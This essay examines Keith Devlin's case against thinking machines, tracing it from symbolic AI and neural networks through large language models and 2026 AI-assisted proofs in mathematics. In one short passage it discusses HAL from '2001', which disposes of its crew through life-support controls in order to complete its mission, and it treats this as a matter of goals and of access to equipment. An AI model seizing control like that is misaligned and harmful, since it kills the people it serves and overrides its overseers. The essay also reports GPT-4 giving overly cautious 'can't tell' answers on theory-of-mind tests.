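Carlotta Pavese, who is on their side of the debate, tries to make the practical mode of presentation less mysterious by modelling it on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, so a system that represents a task this way can perform it. This is awkward for Devlin, because Pavese treats a program as a good model of knowing how, while his argument needs programs to be the standard example of something that lacks such knowledge.

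### What a program can have

Even symbolic programs contained more than lists of facts. MYCIN kept its medical rules in a list, but another part of the program carried out the inferences without needing a further rule that explained how. For the same reason, no computer gets stuck like Carroll's pupil. Ryle held that people show that they know a rule of inference by using it, and by that test MYCIN had a modest amount of know-how.

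AI researchers had argued among themselves about whether programs should store knowledge as procedures or as statements. The University at Buffalo's reading list on the dispute, *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, begins with Ryle's address. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, held that intelligence depends on using large amounts of diverse knowledge "in procedural ways". Devlin could answer that MYCIN merely went through the motions, and that Ryle was talking about intelligent performance. That seems fair for mere rule-followers like MYCIN, but it makes the question depend on how well programs perform, and nobody can settle that for programs not yet written.

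Neural networks are a bigger problem for him. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs, x₁ to xₙ, by a connection strength, w₁ to wₙ, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until the network gives the right responses. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained such a device, the perceptron, to sort patterns into classes. Nobody gave it a rule for telling the patterns apart, and none is stated in its connection strengths. Yet an ordinary digital computer can run both the network and its training procedure.

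Dreyfus and Dreyfus made this distinction in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* in 1988. They thought symbolic AI was failing because its researchers falsely assumed that every area of life has a theory that someone could write down. Neural network researchers didn't have to assume that. The brothers discuss a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. A few of its internal units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no such interpretation.

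A computer simulating a network still follows exact rules for manipulating symbols, but this does not save Devlin's premise. The rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, and they would be the same if the network were learning to recognize faces or to steer a car. The Dreyfuses warn against confusing such symbols, the bare zeros and ones of a Turing machine, with the symbols of symbolic AI, which stand for things in the world. If exact rules at the lowest level turned a skill into a list of facts, then a brain's skills would also be lists of facts if its neurons obey the laws of physics.

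The Dreyfuses were not optimistic about networks, which they thought might "simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Any set of examples fits many patterns, and they worried that a network might generalize in a way that no person would find reasonable. They suggested that a network might require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body to share people's sense of what is reasonable. These doubts are serious, but they are different from the one about knowing how and knowing that, and experiments can provide evidence about them.

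Devlin knew this field well. In the 1980s he was excited by the work of David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, who were trying to model how the brain works, and he recalls getting to know both men at Stanford. So it is odd that his 1997 conclusion covers every program on a digital computer. Gross's bracketed "logic-based" makes the argument much better but limits it to one kind of AI. One can also share Devlin's hostility to Descartes and draw the opposite conclusion about machines. According to the London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, Brian Cantwell Smith takes the success of neural networks where symbolic AI failed as evidence that Descartes was wrong about understanding.

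### HAL's birthday

Devlin also supports the broad claim with the slow progress of speech recognition. *Why 2001 Won't be 2001* (Devlin, 1997), a column abridged from the book, marked the fictional birthday of HAL, the talking computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In it, Devlin notes that AT&T took over thirty years to build a system that could reliably recognize the words "yes", "no" and "collect" in a range of accents. This slow progress was a fair measure of how far off HAL was, but it is poor evidence that such a machine is impossible.

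Devlin also appeals to the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose brain damage had impaired their emotions. They scored well on standard tests of intelligence and logic but often acted in ways that badly harmed their own interests. Devlin infers that logic alone does not produce intelligent behaviour. The cases support this conclusion for people, but to extend it to every computer, he would have to show that no program could do for a machine what emotions do for a person.

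The other scientist is the linguist Steven Pinker, who compared the human facility for language to an organ. Devlin takes this to mean that language is instinctive and organic, not "a learned, computational" process. Pinker does think language is largely an instinct, but in *The Language Instinct*, the book Devlin cites, he also defends the theory that thinking is a form of computation. Language could be both instinctive and computational, because a biological organ can compute.

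### Paperclip eyebrows

Devlin also argues that people see intelligence where there is none. According to Caro in Times Higher Education, the book discusses programs that seem to understand but on closer inspection deliver "mere empty illusions". One is ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, which Brey (2001) dates to 1966. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT programmed it to search for keywords and turn the user's own words into a reply. If a user typed "I am unhappy", the reply might be a question about how long the user had been unhappy, though the program had no understanding of unhappiness. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

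In *Leveraging Human Intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, Devlin (2015) describes falling for a similar trick. In a Japanese robotics lab, he saw a metal frame with a camera where the nose and mouth would be. Two white balls with painted pupils sat above the camera, with a pair of large paperclips above them for eyebrows. A simple program turned the head and eyes towards anyone who moved, and raised and lowered the paperclips while that person spoke. Everyone in the room knew how it worked, but Devlin still had a clear sense throughout his visit that the robot was curious and could follow what he said.

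In 1997 Devlin blamed talk of thinking machines on "years of hype". He later explained it with the research of his Stanford colleague Clifford Nass, who found that a few simple cues are enough to make people treat a device as an intelligent agent. The later explanation is better because it also covers people who know exactly what the device is.

It follows that a machine's seeming intelligent is weak evidence that it is. The arithmetic of the taxi witness shows why. Suppose observers feel that a machine is intelligent in 95% of cases where it is, but also in 90% of cases where it isn't. Someone who gave a machine a 15% chance of being intelligent should, after hearing that it impressed the observers, raise the figure only to about 15.7%:

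(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.90) ≈ 0.157.

The figure still rises slightly. Paperclip eyebrows don't show that no machine is intelligent, just as bad witnesses don't show that there are no blue taxis. We can also look for better evidence than a feeling in a lab, such as whether a machine can solve problems that are new to it.

Devlin bases the stronger claim on the meaning of the word "thinking". If thinking means what people do with their brains, he writes, it is "sheer hubris" to say that any machine we have built does it. But he also insists that we are nowhere near understanding people, and someone who doesn't know what people do when they think can't be sure that a machine isn't doing it. His definition is also looser than it sounds, since he allows that other animals may think and calls people "biological machines". His conclusion is accordingly more careful than it was in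 1997, when he saw "plenty of evidence" that machine intelligence was unachievable. In 2015 he says he sees no evidence that it is possible.

### Machines that decide

In the Edge essay, Devlin also says he expects HAL-like devices that rule over people to remain science fiction. He worries instead that people are handing decisions to machines that "very definitely do not think", particularly in national defence, health care and finance. He would let such a machine clean the house, book a flight or drive a car, but not serve on a jury or make a crucial decision about a hospital procedure. His willingness to let it drive is surprising, given how many people a bad driver can kill.

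The worry was not new. Devlin (2001) republished most of the HAL column in *Mathematics, Limited* because the incoming US president seemed committed to a computer-controlled missile defence system. The Dreyfuses had a related fear that people would start to distrust any judgment they couldn't reduce to rules. Their example is a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and is certain which gun fired a particular bullet. A jury will ignore him unless he can give a chain of reasons about individual scratches, though he is not an expert at producing such reasons.

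Most of Devlin's worry does not depend on his claim that machines do not think. He concedes that machines often decide "much more effectively and reliably than people can", so the danger must be that they sometimes go wrong and that people trust them too much. The paperclip robot is a good reason to expect too much trust. But people could also trust a thinking machine too much, and it could still be wrong. Perhaps the jury is an exception. One might feel that a defendant deserves a verdict from somebody who understands what prison is, however accurate the machine, and in that case it matters whether the machine understands anything.

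Devlin's dismissal of HAL depends much more on the claim that machines do not think, which makes it weaker. In his retelling, HAL works out that the best way to complete its mission is to get rid of the crew, and it controls their life support. Getting rid of them requires a goal, good decisions and access to the equipment. Devlin grants that machines can make good decisions, so he can't rule out a dangerous HAL just by denying that it would think. He would need to show that such machines will stay too narrow, or that people will keep them away from the controls.

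### The reviews

Gross, in Wilson Quarterly, liked the history and the observations about conversation, but wrote of Devlin's claim about machine intelligence that "Devlin does not prove it". He expected readers to applaud or deride the claim according to their enthusiasms. He thought Devlin had shown that the formulas proposed so far are too simple to capture communication, which falls well short of showing that the whole analytic tradition has failed. Publishers Weekly said readers would find the book a fascinating journey and would find plenty to argue with. It predicted that AI experts would object, and they had grounds to, given how long they had been debating procedures and neural networks.

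Davis, in SIAM News, found the book "stimulating to the point of annoyance" and skipped most of the arguments. Caro called the rejection of rules a last resort, but Harold D. Shane of Baruch College recommended the book to anyone frustrated by dealing with computers. *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and AI, published an eight-page review, *Keith Devlin, goodbye, Descartes* (2000).

On balance, reviewers liked the book as a history and as a provocation. Gross, Davis and Caro doubted that Devlin had justified his farewell to Descartes. Gross addressed the argument about know-how most directly and was not persuaded by it.

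## How the argument fares with systems that learn

Devlin's 1997 verdict covered every program on a digital computer, and large language models have become its hardest test. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made such models famous, and Anthropic's Claude.

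### From predicting text to solving problems

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, which a program cuts into tokens (words and pieces of words). At each point the network gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a story reads "'It's cold in here,' said Nancy, so John closed the window", and the network gives "window" a probability of 0.2 after "closed the". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, here −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each connection strength would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the strengths slightly to lower it. If "window" then gets 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39.

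The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network will predict such stories better if its connection strengths somehow reflect that cold air comes in through windows and that people drop hints, but nobody enters either fact by hand.

A network with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore also train it on good answers written by people. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the network towards the kind people prefer. Then they give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. The network makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

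The trained system is not a list of if-then rules, and it contains no axioms about polite requests. This supports Devlin in one way, because the programs that finally held fluent conversations did not do so by translating sentences into logical form, but they run on ordinary digital computers.

### Devlin on ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT* (2023), Devlin admits that the new systems surprised him. He writes that people who had followed AI for decades expected language models to fail, and that even ChatGPT's developers did not foresee how "convincing" the results would be. He attributes this to human readers, who readily see intelligence in anything that talks. He also tested the program on his old field by asking for the ten most influential set theorists of the past seventy years. He agreed with six of the names, but the other four had worked too early, and the list left out Robert Solovay, who in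 his view had dominated the field.

Devlin (2023) wrote in *Does AI Pose a Threat to Mathematics Education?* that such systems operate "at the level of syntax, not semantics". A month later, in *When Patterns Mislead* (2023), he called them vastly scaled-up versions of ELIZA, though with a very different architecture. He said they learn how often patterns occur in text, not what the text means or whether it is true.

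This is his old complaint about logic, applied to a machine that works quite differently. The complaint is right about the input, since the early ChatGPT took in only text. But Devlin also describes the program as predicting words by searching a large corpus, and a trained network doesn't search its training text. It has only its connection strengths, which is why it can handle sentences nobody has written before. His remark that the system has no built-in notion of truth describes text prediction well, but it fits the later training on checkable problems much less well, because that training rewards a correct answer even if most text on the internet has it wrong. This applies only to truths a program can check, which include many in mathematics.

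Devlin also compares "artificial intelligence" to "counterfeit money", which looks like money but lacks the right connection to a society and its financial system. (In 1996 he had used the same comparison for soft mathematics, which he was recommending.) A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because being money depends on who issued it. But a valid proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, and the jet in Devlin's own example really flies. The comparison assumes that intelligence is more like money than like flight, which is the point in dispute.

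Devlin was more optimistic about people and machines working together, which he calls intelligence augmentation. He reports that ChatGPT alone scored 43% on a British mathematics exam for 18-year-olds, but 96% once Wolfram Research had connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program built for exact mathematics. He correctly expected many more such pairings.

Devlin made his most testable statements in March 2024. He argued that humans can solve some mathematical problems that AI can't, and suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example, though he admitted that nobody could prove such a claim. He based it on the view that mathematical concepts stand on towers of abstraction that begin in the physical and social world. Mathematicians climb these towers as students, so the symbols mean something to them, whereas a language model has only the text at the top. He also guessed that mathematicians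 would soon get valuable help from language models on problems like the Riemann hypothesis, mainly by using them to find patterns across a literature too big for anyone to read. He called an original theorem from a model "not impossible (though perhaps highly unlikely)".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. A smooth function, Li(x), approximates it well, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant C

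|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

for every x from 2 upwards. In Riemann's own terms, all the interesting zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line.

Claude first attempted the Riemann hypothesis largely alone. Anthropic describes an August 2026 result, on the share of the zeta function's zeros that provably lie on the critical line, as an unintended by-product of asking the model to resolve the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself, while the people involved offered little more than encouragement. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself.

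In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. According to his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

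In one example he gives, mathematicians had long ago proved a relative of the hypothesis. One argument for it, due to Stepanov, uses multiplicity, which is how many times over a function is zero at a point. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each contributing a little. Claude proposed that a sum over numbers up to X needs a chain about √X long, so a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

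The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants the human to get more of the credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that the proof took months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. The August attempt gives him some support, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the later work could also build on mathematics that had appeared in the meantime.

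Devlin's prediction that AI would soon help with the hypothesis came true in under three years, though what Alpöge describes goes beyond assistance. His suggestion that AI might be unable to solve the problem strictly still stands, because a person took part, but the reason he gave for it holds up less well. If understanding comes from climbing the towers and a model only matches patterns in text, the human should supply the leaps while the model does the searching. But by Alpöge's account, the surprising ideas near the end of this proof came from the model.

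Perhaps they came from searching after all. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador likens Claude's approach to the brute force with which Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and notes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He may be right. If so, Devlin's description of the machine would hold, but he would have to concede that search can solve a great problem. Devlin was not alone in underestimating what such a machine could do. Zador reports that five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take something beyond current AI.

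### A result without a human partner

A computer science problem called 3-SAT provides a cleaner test of originality. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n letters satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "p or q or not-r". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 letters. Faster methods were known, but their running times still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that exponential growth was unavoidable, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

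It is false. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. As an illustration of how much this could matter, a method that took 2 to the power √n steps would need only 1,024 steps for 100 letters. That isn't Anthropic's bound, and a result of this type needn't give a program that is fast in practice.

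The paper credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. According to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026), the paper names Claude as the sole author and states that the model found the core algorithm with no human intervention. OpenAI announced its own refutation on the same day. OpenAI also released 377 mathematical results that October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

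So Devlin was wrong that an original theorem was highly unlikely. He could point out that people trained the model and that its knowledge of the field came from human papers, but much the same is true of a doctoral student. He could also say that the model found a pattern in the existing literature, which is how he thought it might happen. His account of the mechanism may then be right, but we can no longer infer much from it about what such systems can't do. The result also suggests that these systems are useful for more than intelligence augmentation.

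### Logic as the checker

Formal logic played a large part in both results, though not the part that symbolic AI gave it. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. He published no readable account. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

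The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

Like Boole's algebra, Lean works without regard to what its symbols mean. That may make logic a poor model of the mind, as Devlin thought, but it is ideal for a proof checker, because persuasive wording can't affect the result. In 2023 Devlin wrote that nobody could ever be sure a language model's output was correct, so users had to check it themselves. In mathematics, Lean can now do most of that checking.

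Formal verification can't supply all of the meaning, because someone has to check that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and that requires knowing what mathematicians mean by it. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

People also want to know why the theorem is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that at the moment "we don't even know". In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the written version of the proof at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier given a figure of 250,000, but admitted it was a joke.

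The proof is quickly getting shorter. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten the Lean code in about 76,000 lines. Explanations are coming more slowly. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but doesn't prove them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound underived. This fits Devlin's view that mathematics is about meaning as well as correct strings of symbols. But the fact that people don't yet understand Claude's proof is no evidence that Claude doesn't understand it.

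### Gloves, hints and faux pas

Devlin's book is mostly about conversation rather than mathematics, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested language models directly on implied meaning. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Laura Ruis and colleagues gave models short exchanges, such as one in which a person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another replies "I wore gloves". The model has to say whether the reply means yes or no. People were right about 86% of the time. Models trained only to predict text did far worse, often not much better than guessing. Further training on instructions helped a great deal, and GPT-4 matched the human average when prompted to reason step by step.

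In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and two other models with 1,907 people on several tests. One test was closer to Devlin's example, in that a character drops a hint and the subject has to say what the character wants. GPT-4 did better than the people on that test but worse at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. It tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 chose correctly, so its errors seem to have come from excessive caution rather than a failure to make the inference.

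These models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so their successes matter more than their failures. Those successes suggest that a network can learn much of the context, culture and conversational structure that Devlin accused Chomsky of leaving out, without a theory of any of them. That undermines his doubts about machines but doesn't change the case for soft mathematics, because a network's ability to respond to hints doesn't explain how hints work.

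The tests are also easier than John's situation. The writer of a test story has already picked out the few facts that matter, while John has to find them among everything he knows. People also converse with each other over time, repairing misunderstandings and keeping up relationships. Devlin says human language is social "all the way down", and an accurate answer about a four-line story is weak evidence against that.

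### What would count as understanding

The linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the sharpest sceptical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. Bender and Koller argue that meaning links words to what speakers intend, and that a system that learns only from words can't discover that link. Bender and others later described language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase Devlin calls highly accurate.

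The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more cautious. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), she and David Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts and mental models that let people cope with new situations, and they doubt that language models have these in the same way. But they allow that there may be different kinds of understanding. They cite a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense.

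In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the names of squares, never a board or the rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. It did so even when the training data omitted every game with one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't simply have memorized games. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

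The Othello result is good evidence that learning to predict symbols can produce a model of what the symbols describe. It also weakens Devlin's comparison that a language model no more understands its output than a clock has a concept of time. We design a clock's mechanism to follow the time, but nobody built a model of the Othello board into the network, and researchers had to run experiments to find it. His claim that we know how language models work "down to the fine detail" is true of their arithmetic, but not of what the arithmetic achieves.

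Other networks do well without a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds, whereas a driver who knew the city would have found a way around the closures.

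Evidence favours the sceptics when a system performs well but fails after a change that wouldn't bother someone who understood the task. It favours the other side when performance survives such changes, and more strongly when researchers can also find the internal model responsible and show that the answers depend on it. Even then, a result can be hard to interpret. Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that GPT models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, while people coped. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could run code, which suggests that its weakness was in counting letters rather than in seeing the analogy.

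It is less clear what would count against Devlin. He says that AI systems cannot understand "in the sense we humans do", and adds that we can't explain that sense well, even to ourselves. If he means only that a language model lacks a human body and a human life, he is obviously right, and no theorem or conversation could show otherwise. But in 2024 he inferred from this that a model without roots in the world would probably not discover much mathematics. Bender's argument allows for an octopus that can't recognize a stick but is an excellent number theorist. Devlin thinks number theory has its roots in the world too, so the results of October and November 2026 are much harder for him to explain.
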